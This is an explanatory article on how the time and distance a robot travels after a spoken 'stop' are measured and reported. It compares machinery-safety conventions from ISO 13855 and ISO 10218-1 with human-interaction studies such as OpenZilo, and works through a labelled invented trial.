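# Measuring and reporting how long, and how far, a robot moves after a spoken stop

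## From a spoken stop to a robot at rest

Time-to-halt is the time between a stated event in a stop command and a stated event in the robot that receives it. Engineers measure it for machines that move near people, such as mobile bases, humanoids, and factory, surgical and wheelchair-mounted arms. When the command is spoken, time-to-halt can include the time it takes for a person to react and speak, for software to recognise the word, and for the motors and brakes to bring the machine to rest. Stopping distance is how far the robot, or a named point on it, travels between the same two events.

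A stopping time or distance means little until its start and end events are defined, and researchers define them differently. Two laboratories can measure the same stop and correctly report half a second and more than two seconds. In *OpenZilo*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to showing this on real hardware. Ten members of their laboratory wore a ring containing a microphone and steered a wheeled four-legged robot with Mandarin commands. The median time to a verified stationary state was 1.32 s from the end of the spoken stop command and 2.18 s from the cue that prompted the person to stop the robot. The medians come from two studies that share some trials, and both exclude attempts in which the robot failed to stop, so the 0.86 s difference is only a rough guide to how long people took to react and speak. But both studies used the same end event, so most of the difference probably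 comes from their different start events.

### The events in order

A stop begins when a person sees a reason for it, such as a child stepping into the robot's path or the gripper closing on the wrong thing. In an experiment, a cue stands in for the reason, and the experimenter knows when it appeared. In ordinary use, there is seldom a record of that moment. The person then reacts and starts to speak. Utterance onset is when the sound of the command begins, and word end is when it ends.

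After word end, speech software must decide whether the speaker has finished, usually by waiting for a stretch of silence. Engineers call this step endpointing, and the moment the software decides is the endpoint decision. People also pause in the middle of sentences, so a short silence limit cuts them off and a long one delays every command. In *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), a study of Turkish speech, the median pause inside a speaker's turn lasted 0.50 s, and a fixed limit that interrupted no more than 10% of such pauses had to wait 1.38 s at the end of every turn. Designers of faster systems aim for a much shorter wait. *Next-Turn* (2026) gives 320 ms after the true end of speech as a standard low-latency target. None of these figures comes from stop commands. A general-purpose silence timer runs its full length even after a single shouted "stop", which has no pause inside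 it.

The recogniser then produces a transcript, but in many systems it cannot start until it has received the whole utterance. *Phoenix-VAD* (2025) describes this arrangement and reports 284 ms of processing on one workstation graphics card for a recogniser joined to a separate turn detector. *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots*, a National Science Foundation workshop report (2020), explains that such designs are common because a component is far easier to build if it can wait for a complete result from the one before it. Each of these waits adds to the total delay.

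Software must next determine whether the words mean "stop". The program in *Voice control interface for surgical robot assistants* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2024) compares the transcript with seven stored commands, counts the wrong, missing and extra words, and picks the closest match if it is close enough. Other systems pass the transcript to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which can call a stop function among many others. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) timed such models in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*. With the full conversation history included, the median time per operator command ranged from 1.26 s for a small model on a local graphics card to 5.9 s for the slowest cloud service. These times include neither speech nor motion, because the tests used scripted text commands of many kinds and simulated sensor readings, which the model had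 to check first. They still give some indication of the delay a language model can add.

A keyword detector avoids most of this because it listens for one or two fixed words and needs no conversation. In *VoiceGuard*, Xiao and Cossovich (2026) mounted a low-cost arm beside a wheelchair tray and ran a detector for "stop" and "pause" continuously on a laptop. The detector sent its output directly to the arm's controller, bypassing the language model that handled every other request. The arm halted in all 20 trials, with a median of 210 ms from the end of the utterance to the last joint motion. That is about a sixth of the 1.32 s that Ding and colleagues measured between similar events, but the detector may not account for the whole difference, since a small arm and a rolling quadruped stop differently.

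After the decision to stop, software or wiring has to deliver a stop signal to the robot's controller. Many navigation programs send motion commands in batches, and a robot may finish its current batch before it acts on a new command. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WAVE-Go*, found in simulation that waiting for the batch to end added an average delay of 0.25 s for batches of 4 commands and 1.45 s for batches of 16. Cancelling the pending commands removed that delay.

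From the stop signal onward, the chain is electrical and mechanical. The robot can start to decelerate within milliseconds. *Safe Stopping Distance*, a chapter in an industrial robot manual, gives about 7.1 ms between the internal stop command and the start of deceleration, plus a 10 ms filter if the signal arrives through an external safety input. The robot is at a standstill once every axis of an arm, or the base of a mobile robot, has stayed below a stated speed for a stated time. In nine simulated trials, Li and colleagues' robot took between 1.38 and 2.26 s to settle after the software published a zero-speed command. The faster it had been moving, the longer it took.

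Comparing two published figures by size alone is therefore risky. Davila and colleagues report an average of 1.29 s for "stop" with a surgical robot, and Ding and colleagues report 1.32 s. Both times are measured from the end of speech, but the first ends when the robot begins its response and the second ends when the robot is stationary. The surgical arm's deceleration would add to the 1.29 s.

### Brakes, torque and the stop categories

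Two events remain: the mechanical brakes engage, and the drives lose the ability to produce torque. Whether torque removal comes before or after standstill depends on the kind of stop. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists in short form:

- Category 0 is an immediate removal of power.
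- Category 1 is a controlled stop under power, followed by removal of power once the robot has stopped.
- Category 2 is a controlled stop after which the drives keep their power.

A category 0 stop removes torque while the robot is still moving. An axis without motor power keeps turning by inertia, according to Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction*, so the brakes have to act at the same moment. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path and removes torque after standstill. The delay before torque removal can be fixed. According to *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of the manual for the IRC5 industrial controller, the servos bring the machine to rest and the drive units lose power after about 1 second. Timing that machine until torque removal would mostly measure the fixed delay. A category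 2 stop never removes torque, so a measurement that waited for torque removal would never end. Researchers disagree about which of these events should end the measurement.

Cutting the power is not necessarily the quickest way to stop a robot. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) reports average stop times below 85.8 ms for an arm that a control loop held in its last position, compared with a reference value of 400 ms for a stop by disconnecting the power. The size of the difference is uncertain because 85.8 ms is a calculated worst-case time to collision and 400 ms is an estimate. A faster stop under power is still plausible, since a powered motor can push against the motion, while an unpowered one relies on friction.

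A spoken stop that travels through ordinary software often ends as a command for zero speed, with the drives still on. From the outside this resembles a category 2 stop, but the resemblance does not make it as reliable as a certified safety function. The stop categories describe what happens to the power, not how dependable the signal is.

### An invented trial

The following invented example shows how much the reported time and distance depend on the choice of events, even when the robot behaves identically. A mobile base drives in a straight line at 1.0 m/s. A person sees a cue at 0 s and says "stop". The recogniser waits for half a second of silence, and a language model processes the transcript. The base then brakes at a constant 2 m/s² and comes to rest in a category 1 stop. For each event, the table gives the time and distance remaining until the base comes to rest.

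| Event | Time since cue (s) | Time left to standstill (s) | Distance left to standstill (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue (reason to stop) | 0.00 | 2.55 | 2.30 |
| Utterance onset | 0.35 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Word end | 0.75 | 1.80 | 1.55 |
| Endpoint decision | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.05 |
| Transcript | 1.45 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Decision to stop | 1.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Stop signal | 2.00 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Start of deceleration | 2.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
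| Standstill | 2.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Torque removal | 2.75 | – | – |

A paper could report any figure in the third column as the robot's stopping time. The time to standstill is 2.20 s from utterance onset, 1.80 s from word end, and 0.55 s from the stop signal. Measuring to torque removal instead would add 0.20 s to each.

The distances follow from a short derivation. Between the start event and the start of deceleration the base keeps its speed, so it covers speed × delay. While it brakes, its speed falls evenly to zero. The braking takes speed ÷ deceleration, and the average speed over that time is half the initial speed. Multiplying the two gives speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration). Altogether:

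distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

At 1.0 m/s, with a deceleration of 2 m/s², the robot travels 1.0² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 m while braking, whichever start event is used. The start event changes only the delay before braking, and so the total distance. The delay is 1.70 s from utterance onset, for a total of 1.95 m; 1.30 s from word end, for 1.55 m; and 0.05 s from the stop signal, for 0.30 m.

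At this speed the delay adds far more distance than the braking. Of the 1.55 m that the base travels after word end, it covers 1.30 m before it starts to slow down. Brakes twice as strong would save 12.5 cm, while dropping the half-second wait for silence would save 50 cm. The base covers 1.20 m between word end and the decision, and a good keyword detector could shorten that a great deal. Braking makes up a larger share of the total as the robot goes faster, because the distance covered during the delay grows in proportion to speed and the braking distance grows with its square. At 2.0 m/s the base would need 1.00 m to brake.

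The formula assumes a steady speed, a constant deceleration and a straight path, and real robots fit these assumptions only loosely. *Safe Stopping Distance* also gives a formula for industrial arms, but describes its results as approximate because stopping time varies with the arm's posture, its condition and the set-up around it. It tells users to measure on their own system.

Most published start and end events follow the conventions of one of three fields. Machinery-safety engineers usually time from the stop signal, or from the sensor that triggers it, until the machine comes to rest or, in the terms of the safeguarding standard ISO 13855, reaches the intended reduction in risk. Human-interaction researchers start with the person, at a cue or a spoken word, and end when they see that the robot has stopped. Robot-learning papers tend to report a separate latency for each component, often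 measured without a moving robot. *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* (2025), for example, uses a software timer that runs from just before the request to the language model until just after its reply.

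## The machinery-safety view: from the stop signal to reduced risk

Machinery-safety engineers measure stopping time to decide how far from a machine its safeguards must be. A light curtain, for example, triggers a stop when a person interrupts its light beams. If the curtain is too close to a robot, someone can walk through the beams and reach the arm before it stops. So the engineer multiplies the longest time the stop can take by the speed at which people approach, and places the curtain at least that far from the robot.

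The stopping time used to position a light curtain has to be an upper bound. If the engineer used the average, a person who walked in during a slower stop could reach the arm before it came to rest. The stopping time also has to be repeatable, because the curtain may stay in place for years and an inspector must be able to check the figure. Both requirements favour a start event that an instrument can record to the millisecond, such as a switch opening. How quickly people notice danger and react varies too much, so the method leaves it out and represents the person only by a fixed approach speed.

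Starting the measurement at a signal also lets the different companies that make the light curtain, the safety controller and the robot each state the longest time their own product takes. Whoever assembles the installation adds these times together. A single time measured from a person's voice to a stationary robot is much harder to reuse, because it holds for one combination of speaker, microphone, software and machine. A laboratory that replaced only the speech recogniser would have to repeat the whole experiment.

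### The definitions in ISO 13855

The main reference for this method is ISO 13855, *Safety of machinery*, now in its third edition (2024). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sells the full text. The free preview contains the definitions but ends before the chapter on calculation.

The central quantity is the overall system response time, T, which ISO defines as the interval between the actuation of the sensing function and the achievement of the intended risk reduction. With a light curtain, T begins when the curtain detects the body and ends when the risk has fallen to the level the designer intended, usually when the machine has stopped. T typically includes an allowance for measurement uncertainty and for conditions such as friction.

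The 2010 edition called this quantity "overall system stopping performance", a term the 2024 edition marks as deprecated. The new name is clearer because T is a time, so a larger value is worse, and "performance" could suggest that larger is better. Dropping "stopping" also fits the definition, since the risk can sometimes fall far enough while parts of the machine are still moving.

"Response time" has a narrower meaning, which is the maximum time between the event that triggers a safeguarding device and the moment the device reaches its intended state. For a light curtain, that state is a switched-off output, which it may reach before the robot begins to slow down. Readers of a robotics paper therefore need to check what "response time" covers, because a safety engineer uses it for the sensor alone and a psychologist would probably take it to mean the person's reaction.

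Stopping distance is how far the hazard travels from when the safety function is initiated until the intended risk reduction is achieved. The definition refers to the hazard as well as the machine because the two can move separately. ISO gives the example of a rotating laser beam, which can sweep across a room while the machine parts stay where they are.

By definition, T begins when the sensing function actuates, but stopping distance is measured from when the safety function begins. With a light curtain, these moments are so close that the difference hardly matters. With speech, they could be more than a second apart if the sensing function actuates when the microphone has picked up the word and the safety function begins when software decides to stop. In the invented trial above, the time from word end to standstill is 1.80 s, while the distance from the decision to standstill is only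 0.35 m. An author could report those two figures together and defend both from the standard's wording, even though the robot moved 1.55 m during the 1.80 s.

### From a time to a distance

The formula itself is in the part of the standard that ISO sells. Pilz, a manufacturer of safety equipment, publishes an account of it in Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*:

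S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the separation distance in millimetres, measured from where the protective device actuates to the edge of the hazard zone. It must be at least 100 mm.

K is the approach speed, 2000 mm/s for a reaching arm or hand and 1600 mm/s for a walking person. The designer can start with the higher value and, if S exceeds 500 mm, recalculate with the lower one, but S must then be at least 500 mm. For example, if T is 0.28 s and the other terms are zero, S is 560 mm at 2000 mm/s, so the designer can use the lower speed. At 1600 mm/s, S is 448 mm, which must be raised to 500 mm.

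ISO describes its approach speeds as proven by time and practical experience, but they exclude running, jumping and falling, and the standard covers only people aged 14 and over. It therefore does not cover a child under 14 who steps into a robot's path, which is an ordinary reason for shouting "stop".

T is the overall system response time. An engineer can measure it, taking the highest of ten results, or calculate it by adding the response time of the safety-related control devices, the time until the machine stops, and a tolerance. The sum has no separate term for speech processing. To include it, a designer would have to count the microphone, the recogniser and the decision software as safety-related devices, and then show that they qualify.

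DDS, the reaching distance, is how far a part of the body can travel undetected before the safeguard actuates. For example, a hand can slip between two widely spaced beams and travel some way before the arm behind it interrupts one. Where several supplements could apply, the designer uses the largest.

Z covers anything else the application requires. Pilz mentions measurement uncertainty, reflections that can disturb an optical sensor, and brakes that lose torque. Because brakes can lose torque, the distance has to remain sufficient when the machine no longer stops as well as it did when it was tested.

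The choice of start event has a large effect on the result. For the invented trial, with K at 1600 mm/s, the first term of the formula gives:

- from the stop signal, 1600 × 0.55 = 880 mm
- from word end, 1600 × 1.80 = 2880 mm

Both results exclude the additions for DDS and Z. The distances differ by exactly 2 m, although the robot and the stop are the same. Every extra tenth of a second in T adds 160 mm, so the half-second wait for silence alone adds 800 mm.

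This version of the formula assumes that the hazard stays in one place. The 2024 edition added a calculation for machines that move around, for cases where nobody knows from which direction a person will come. It contains one more term, SM, for the movement of the hazard itself. Pilz gives it as follows, for a constant acceleration and deceleration:

SM = v0 × T − (d / 2) × tm² + (a / 2) × tSRP/CS²

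Here v0 is the machine's initial speed, d its deceleration and a its possible acceleration. The time tm relates to mechanical inertia and is taken here as the braking time, and tSRP/CS is the response time of the safety control system. The first two parts rewrite the distance formula from the previous section as the distance travelled at full speed during the whole of T, minus the distance saved by braking. For the invented base, measured from the stop signal, they give 1000 × 0.55 − (2000 / 2) × 0.5² = 550 − 250 = 300 mm, the same 0.30 m as before.

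The table applies both terms to four possible start events, assuming the base drives at a steady 1.0 m/s while a person walks towards it. It leaves out DDS and Z.

| Start event | T (s) | K × T (mm) | SM (mm) | Sum (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signal | 0.55 | 880 | 300 | 1180 |
| Word end | 1.80 | 2880 | 1550 | 4430 |
| Utterance onset | 2.20 | 3520 | 1950 | 5470 |
| Cue | 2.55 | 4080 | 2300 | 6380 |

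The acceleration term in SM is zero here because the base keeps a steady speed. When the base accelerates, the term grows with the square of the control system's response time. A base speeding up by 1 m/s every second would add about 1 mm during a delay of 0.05 s, and 845 mm during the 1.30 s between word end and the start of deceleration. It would also have to brake from a higher speed after the delay, which this form of the formula does not include. That omission is negligible for a control system that reacts within a few hundredths of a second, but it would be serious for a speech system.

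### The stopping annex in ISO 10218-1

For a robot, the machine's share of T comes from the manufacturer's data. ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, has had an annex on stopping data since at least the 2011 edition. In the British version, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2011), this is Annex B, "Stopping time and distance metric". The annex is normative, so it is part of the requirements. The introduction to that edition lists an updated stopping time and distance metric among its revisions.

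The annex then became Annex I in a draft for comment, ISO's *Robotics* (2020), under the title "Stopping time and distance measurement". In the edition now in force, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), it is Annex H, with the same title. It is still normative and takes up one page.

The 2025 edition also has two clauses that are missing from the earlier draft's table of contents: 5.5.6, "Stopping time limiting", and 5.5.7, "Stopping distance limiting". The final draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), already included them. Both belong to a group of safety functions that includes speed monitoring and monitored standstill. Their titles suggest that they keep the robot's stopping time or distance below a chosen limit, perhaps by limiting its speed. If so, they would suit the separation formula well, because a designer could enter a limit that the robot enforces. The free previews show only the titles and page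 numbers of Annex H and these two clauses, so only buyers of the standard can see the test procedure and exact requirements.

The change of letter helps identify which edition a data sheet uses. Annex B of the 2025 edition contains illustrations of spaces, so a manufacturer that cites Annex B for stopping data is using the 2011 edition. The robot maker ABB revised its specification of stopping distances in June 2026 and still describes the contents as required by Annex B. BSI's *Robotics* (2025) records the 2011 edition as withdrawn in the United Kingdom. Withdrawal does not make the older data wrong, since the new edition does not apply to robots built before its publication, and many of those will remain in use for years.

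ISO 10218-2, the companion standard for complete robot installations, appeared three months after the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, but its list of references, in ISO's *Robotics* (2025), cites the 2010 edition. When a reference is dated, only the cited edition applies. ISO 10218-2 also has a clause headed "Minimum distances", a term that the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 deprecates in favour of "separation distance". Standards for a particular kind of machine, such as ISO 10218-2, take precedence over general ones where they differ. The designer of a new robot cell may therefore have good reason to use the older method, so a paper that claims to follow "ISO 13855" should give the year.

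### What manufacturers report as stopping time

Manufacturers publish broadly similar definitions of stop time and stop distance. Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* defines stop time as the time from when a stop signal is generated until the whole manipulator has stopped. Stop distance is the angle each joint turns in that time. The data cover the three joints nearest the base, which travel furthest, and Doosan describes the results as worst cases. It also warns that movement of an overlapping axis can lengthen the stop distance.

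Epson also starts timing from an event in the safety circuit. In its *Appendix C*, a diagram of motor speed against time shows the stopping time starting when a safeguard opens. Its *Appendix B* covers stops that begin with the emergency stop, or with the robot exceeding a monitored limit on its speed, position or joint angle. The opening of a guard door probably comes before the internal signal from which Doosan counts, likely by milliseconds, because the controller has to read the switch first.

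To allow for a single failure, Epson also has the user add 500 ms to the stopping time and assume that each axis travels as far as its mechanical stop, the hard limit of its movement. Epson's *Appendix C* for another robot series gives the same correction. At walking speed, 500 ms adds 800 mm to the separation distance. The assumption about distance is even stricter, because it ignores how much the brakes might shorten the movement and so treats everything the arm can reach as dangerous.

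This allowance shows what a bound means in machinery safety. The distance has to protect a person even when the machine has a fault. The spoken-stop times in the previous section are medians and averages from working systems, and none of them includes a similar allowance.

*Robot stopping distances according to ISO 10218-1*, a ManualsLib copy of part of an ABB specification, gives figures that combine measurement with calculation and include normal hardware and software delays. The figures are for one axis moving at a time, and a movement that uses several axes can take longer to stop. ABB's *Product specification* (2023), for a smaller arm, adds that an axis that is accelerating when the stop begins keeps accelerating during a short delay. The distance of a category 0 stop also varies with the individual brakes and joint friction, so two robots of the same model can differ.

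These stops can be slow. ABB's *Product specification* (2021) gives figures for the IRB 760, a large industrial robot, at maximum speed, load and extension:

| Axis | Category 0 stop (s) | Category 1 stop (s) | Mains power failure (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 1.04 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

For axis 1, K × T is 1200 mm with a category 0 stop and 1904 mm with a category 1 stop, so the light curtain must be 0.7 m farther back for the gentler category 1 stop. The mechanical part of that stop takes 1.19 s, about as long as the entire time from word end to standstill in Ding and colleagues' study of a small mobile robot. For a heavy arm at full speed, a faster speech recogniser would therefore shorten only part of the time between the spoken word and standstill.

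### Applying the method to a spoken stop

The scope of ISO 13855 lists electro-sensitive equipment (such as light curtains, laser scanners and cameras), pressure-sensitive mats and floors, two-hand controls, single hand or foot controls, and interlocking guards. It doesn't list speech devices, so the calculations above extend the standard's formula to spoken stops by inference.

ISO defines electro-sensitive equipment as an assembly for protective tripping or presence sensing that includes a non-contact sensor, a controlling or monitoring device, and an output. A microphone, a keyword detector and a safety relay could arguably meet that definition. But every example in the standard's scope is optical, and the standard defines detection capability as the ability to detect a specified test piece in a specified zone. An equivalent test for a spoken stop would need to specify the word, its loudness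 and the level of background noise.

A spoken stop compares less favourably with the hand and foot controls. A typical control of this kind allows dangerous movement only while the person is pressing it, so the machine stops if the person faints or lets go. With a spoken stop, the robot keeps moving until it detects a command, so it continues when the microphone is broken just as it does when the user is content to let it move.

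S is also hard to apply to speech because it is a distance from a fixed point, where the device actuates, and a speaker can be anywhere within range of the microphone. ISO excludes safeguards, such as a two-hand control on a cable, that a person can carry closer to the hazard than the separation distance without using tools. The same objection seems to apply to the ring microphone that Ding and colleagues tested, because it moves with its wearer. The speaker may also be a colleague across the room who sees the problem first, in which case the distance that matters is between the robot and the person in danger.

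Robot data sheets don't show how long or how far a robot moves after a spoken stop, because they omit everything before the stop signal. In the invented trial, a data sheet would cover only 0.55 s of the 1.80 s between the end of the word and standstill, or 31%. It may not cover even that interval, because many spoken stops end in a zero-speed command, while Doosan's measurement conditions and ABB's stopping specification cover category 0 and category 1 stops. A robot may take longer to stop after a zero-speed command than in a stop of either category.

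ISO 10218-1 also does not cover many of the robots that people talk to. According to ISO's catalogue entry, *Robotics*, the standard does not apply to medical robots, aids for physically impaired people, or service robots to which the public has access. It also excludes hazards from the mobility of robots on mobile platforms. These exclusions appear to cover both the surgical robot of Davila and colleagues and the wheelchair user's arm of Xiao and Cossovich. Ding and colleagues' wheeled quadruped is not an industrial manipulator. In BSI's text, the 2011 edition includes a note that its safety principles could be used for other robots, but the standard does not require their manufacturers to publish a stopping table.

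A designer can still use the formula to rule out a spoken stop if the stopping time is too long. ISO puts the question of whether a safeguard is appropriate for the hazard before any calculation. A short stopping time is not enough to show that a spoken stop is appropriate, because a system that stops quickly when it recognises the word may often fail to recognise it.

Suppose 3 m of clear floor separate a person from the invented base, and each moves towards the other. With DDS and Z at zero, the distance they need is 1600 × T + 1000 × T − 250 mm, which equals 3000 mm when T is 1.25 s. The base needs 0.55 s of that to stop after the stop signal, which leaves 0.70 s for the software to recognise the word and act on it. The invented system takes 1.25 s to do this. Without the half-second wait for silence it would take 0.75 s, and the person would still reach the base before it had stopped.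 At a distance of 1 m, no speech system would be fast enough, because the two would need 1.05 m even if the base began to brake the instant the word ended.

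## The human-interaction view: from the person's command to an observed stop

Human-interaction researchers study how people and robots work together. They measure the time from the person's command to the observed stop, so their results include delays that a robot's data sheet leaves out.

### The case for timing the whole interval

A robot keeps approaching the person in its path throughout the interval, whichever component causes the delay. In the invented trial above, the robot travels 2 m between the cue and the stop signal, and a data sheet would not include any of that distance.

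The robot travels farther if the recogniser misses the first "stop" in that trial. The base normally starts to slow down 1.30 s after the word ends, so until then the person can't tell a missed command from a slow response. If they start to repeat the word 1.5 s after finishing it the first time, the base comes to rest 4.45 s after the cue and has travelled 4.20 m. A measurement from the end of the recognised command would still give 1.80 s. Slow software therefore delays both the robot's response to a recognised command and the moment when the person realises they have to repeat a missed one.

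Robots sometimes miss spoken commands, especially outdoors. Around 2010, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology automated a 2.7-tonne forklift for military warehouses. In *Multimodal Interaction with an Autonomous Forklift*, Correa, Walter and colleagues explain that anyone nearby could order it to stop by shouting a key phrase. A later version also accepted other commands. In *Spoken Command of Large Mobile Robots in Outdoor Environments*, Chuangsuwanich, Cyphers and colleagues tested it on 130 minutes of warehouse recordings that contained 19 shouted commands of all kinds. The system understood 13, missed 2 and misunderstood 4. Most failures happened because the speaker wasn't loud enough, and people usually repeated the command more loudly until it worked. Neither paper gives a stopping time, but one measured only from the last, successful shout would have left out the earlier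 attempts.

The forklift's software also sent the recogniser an extra 640 ms of sound after each apparent end of speech to avoid cutting words off, which probably delayed the response to a shouted stop by at least that long. The software accepted the single word "stop", because that is what people naturally shout, and all 11 of its false alarms were stop commands. During one trial run, a team member shouted "stop stop stop" at a colleague who was holding the emergency stop button, and the forklift's recogniser detected it. The shout wasn't meant for the robot, but a person in danger would have wanted the robot to stop.

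A similar argument supports ending the measurement at an observed stop. Software can recognise a command, and even send a stop signal, without the robot coming to rest. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that act on speech, argues that it is increasingly important to observe an action's effects as well as the system's ability to propose the action.

### The OpenZilo study

Ding and colleagues built OpenZilo, an open-source smart ring, to study how wearable devices can control robots. The ring's microphones pick up speech, and its motion sensor picks up hand gestures. The ring sends both to a nearby computer by Bluetooth. The computer transcribes the speech locally with Whisper base, a small speech-recognition model, and matches the transcript to a short list of Mandarin commands. Another program checks that the command fits the current state of the task before passing it to the robot,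 a four-legged Unitree Go2-W with a wheel at the end of each leg.

The participants were ten laboratory members, eight men and two women aged 20 to 35, who wore the ring on the index finger. They used both speech and gestures, in random order, in two studies.

The command study tested five commands separately: forward, backward, turn left, turn right and stop. Together the participants gave each command 50 times by voice and 50 times by gesture. In the stop trials the robot was already moving, and a trial succeeded only if the command brought it to a verified standstill. A trial failed if an experimenter had to step in or if the robot reached the end of its programmed movement, because a robot that never received the command would also stop there. Timing started when the word or gesture ended.

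The task study was closer to ordinary use. A spoken instruction set the robot driving forward at low speed. The participants then responded to four cues to turn and a final cue to stop, in 50 attempts with speech and 50 with gestures. Timing started when the cue appeared, so the results included the time participants took to react and to speak or move their hand.

In both studies, the timing of each stop ended when the robot reached a verified stationary state. The brackets show the 25th and 75th percentiles of the successful stops.

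| Stop command | Start event | Median time (s) | Successful stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Word end | 1.32 [1.09–1.59] | 48 of 50 |
| Speech | Cue | 2.18 [1.85–2.61] | 47 of 50 |
| Gesture | End of gesture | 0.49 [0.36–0.65] | 46 of 50 |
| Gesture | Cue | 1.24 [1.01–1.52] | 48 of 50 |

Adding the two rows for speech would give 95 successes in 100 spoken stops, but Ding and colleagues decline to pool them. The studies share some stop trials, so a combined total would count those stops twice, and neither study independently confirms the other. The times also start at different events, so their average would not describe any real interval. Subtracting one time from the other within a shared trial would show how long that person took to react and speak, but the paper reports only the separate summaries.

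The 0.49 s from the end of a gesture to standstill includes the braking. If the robot brakes the same way after a spoken command, and from a similar speed, braking takes less than half a second of the 1.32 s for a spoken "stop". Most of the remaining 0.83 s or more probably goes to processing the speech. The median times for the other spoken commands support this, because they were longer, from 1.37 to 1.61 s, even though timing ended as soon as the robot began to move. A fast keyword detector like the one Xiao and Cossovich ran beside a wheelchair tray would therefore probably help this robot too.

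The comparison between speech and gestures also depends on whether the measured time includes the person's response to the cue. Timed from the end of the command, gestures were 0.90 s faster than speech for left turns and 0.81 s faster for right turns. Timed from the cue, they were only 0.58 s faster for turns. For stops, gestures were 0.83 s faster from the end of the command and 0.94 s faster from the cue. This is probably because participants signalled a turn by drawing a circle in the air, which takes a while, and a stop by briefly moving the ring upwards. The explanation is tentative because the robot was also standing still before turns in the command study but moving before them in the task study. A designer who looked only at the delay after the command could overestimate how much time gestures save for turns.

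The task study also shows how failures accumulate over a series of commands. With speech, 90.5% of turns and 94.0% of stops succeeded, but participants completed only 32 of the 50 tasks (64%). This is close to the rate expected if failures were independent and the robot always started correctly, since four turns and a stop would then all succeed in 0.905⁴ × 0.94, or about 63%, of tasks. Testing commands one at a time can therefore make a robot seem reliable even if a person who needs five commands in a row will often have one fail.

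Measuring only recognition accuracy would have missed some of these failures. In the command study, the software correctly recognised 49 of the 50 spoken stops, but only 48 stopped the robot. Across all five commands, 11 of the 237 correctly recognised utterances did not lead to a successful action. The aggregate results don't identify the causes.

### How far the results extend

Including the person makes a measurement less repeatable, which is the machinery-safety engineer's main objection to doing so. In the OpenZilo results, for example, the middle half of the spoken stops spanned 0.50 s when timed from word end and 0.76 s when timed from the cue. An inspector checking whether a robot's brakes had deteriorated would do better with a timing that excludes the person.

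The laboratory cue was also easier to predict than an emergency. Every task ended with a stop, so after the fourth turn the participants could probably guess that it was coming. Someone who unexpectedly sees a child run towards a robot may take longer to react, or may shout something other than the agreed command. The 2.18 s is therefore better evidence about people ready to stop a robot than about people taken by surprise.

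Ding and colleagues describe their participants as a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit. Fifty trials from ten people give less information about the wider population than one trial from each of 50 people would. The paper does not estimate how much the participants differed from one another. It also demonstrates the ring on a humanoid, but all the stopping times come from the wheeled robot.

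The paper says the forward task ran at "low speed" but gives no figure for that speed or for the stopping distance, so readers cannot calculate from the published times how much clear floor the robot needed.

The reported times also do not provide the upper bound that a safety engineer needs. A quarter of the successful spoken stops took 2.61 s or longer from the cue, but the paper gives neither a maximum nor a 95th percentile. The summary excludes failed stops, which matter most to someone in the robot's path. The study also did not measure how often the robot would stop without being asked during ordinary activity.

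### Other tests of spoken stops

Direct measurements of a spoken stop on a moving robot are rare. Apart from OpenZilo, the clearest is Xiao and Cossovich's test of a keyword detector on a small arm, described above. A short search for others, with seven queries across a preprint archive, the medical index PubMed and the web, found none that timed a spoken stop until the robot was at rest. The queries covered mobile robots, wheelchairs, drones, humanoids, a forklift and surgical arms, but none was specific to industrial arms, so further measurements may well exist.

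Some researchers test whether a robot stops on a spoken command but do not time the stop. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *VITA-E*, ran two copies of a model on a Fourier GR2 humanoid, one to carry out the task and one to listen. When the listening copy heard a request to stop, it interrupted the other and sent the robot a halt command. The stop succeeded in all 30 trials. The paper describes the halt as instant but reports no time for it. The average delay it does report, 2.26 s over ten tests, is for the robot's spoken replies. The perfect score does not rule out occasional failures, since a system that failed one stop in twenty would have about a one-in-five chance of passing all 30 trials.

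*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) reports that a robot arm's software detected the word "STOP" in all trials with three participants. The stop stays active until the user says "OKAY", which prevents the arm from resuming by itself. But detecting the command does not guarantee that a robot stops. In the OpenZilo study, one correctly recognised stop command failed to halt the robot.

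Other studies time how long a robot takes to start moving. *Voice-controlled autonomous navigation for smart wheelchairs using ROS-based SLAM* reports an average of 0.8 s, with a standard deviation of 0.15 s, from the voice command to the start of movement over "multiple trials". The wheelchair also made emergency stops, but in response to pedestrians and obstacles its sensors detected. *Embodied Interaction Policy* (2026), which presents a model that can listen while it acts, reports 1.35 s from speech input to the start of the first movement. A separate interruption test used 20 AI-generated speech samples, so there was no human speaker whose reaction could count towards the time. Human judges rated 90% of the model's responses in that test as successful.

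The time a robot takes to start moving after a command is a poor estimate of the time it takes to stop. It includes no braking, and it may include route planning that a stop does not need. A stationary robot is also probably quieter than a moving one, which makes the command easier to recognise. In *Eye and Voice-Controlled Human Machine Interface System for Wheelchairs*, researchers used a stopwatch to time a wheelchair's responses as 15 people drove it over 25 m, but stopping is not among the listed movements (driving forward and backward, crossing a soft surface and turning). For drones, *End-to-End Voice Intent Recognition for Spontaneous Human-Drone Interaction with Naive Users* (2026) reports 7 ms for simple voice commands, but this is the model's computing time and excludes the drone's movement.

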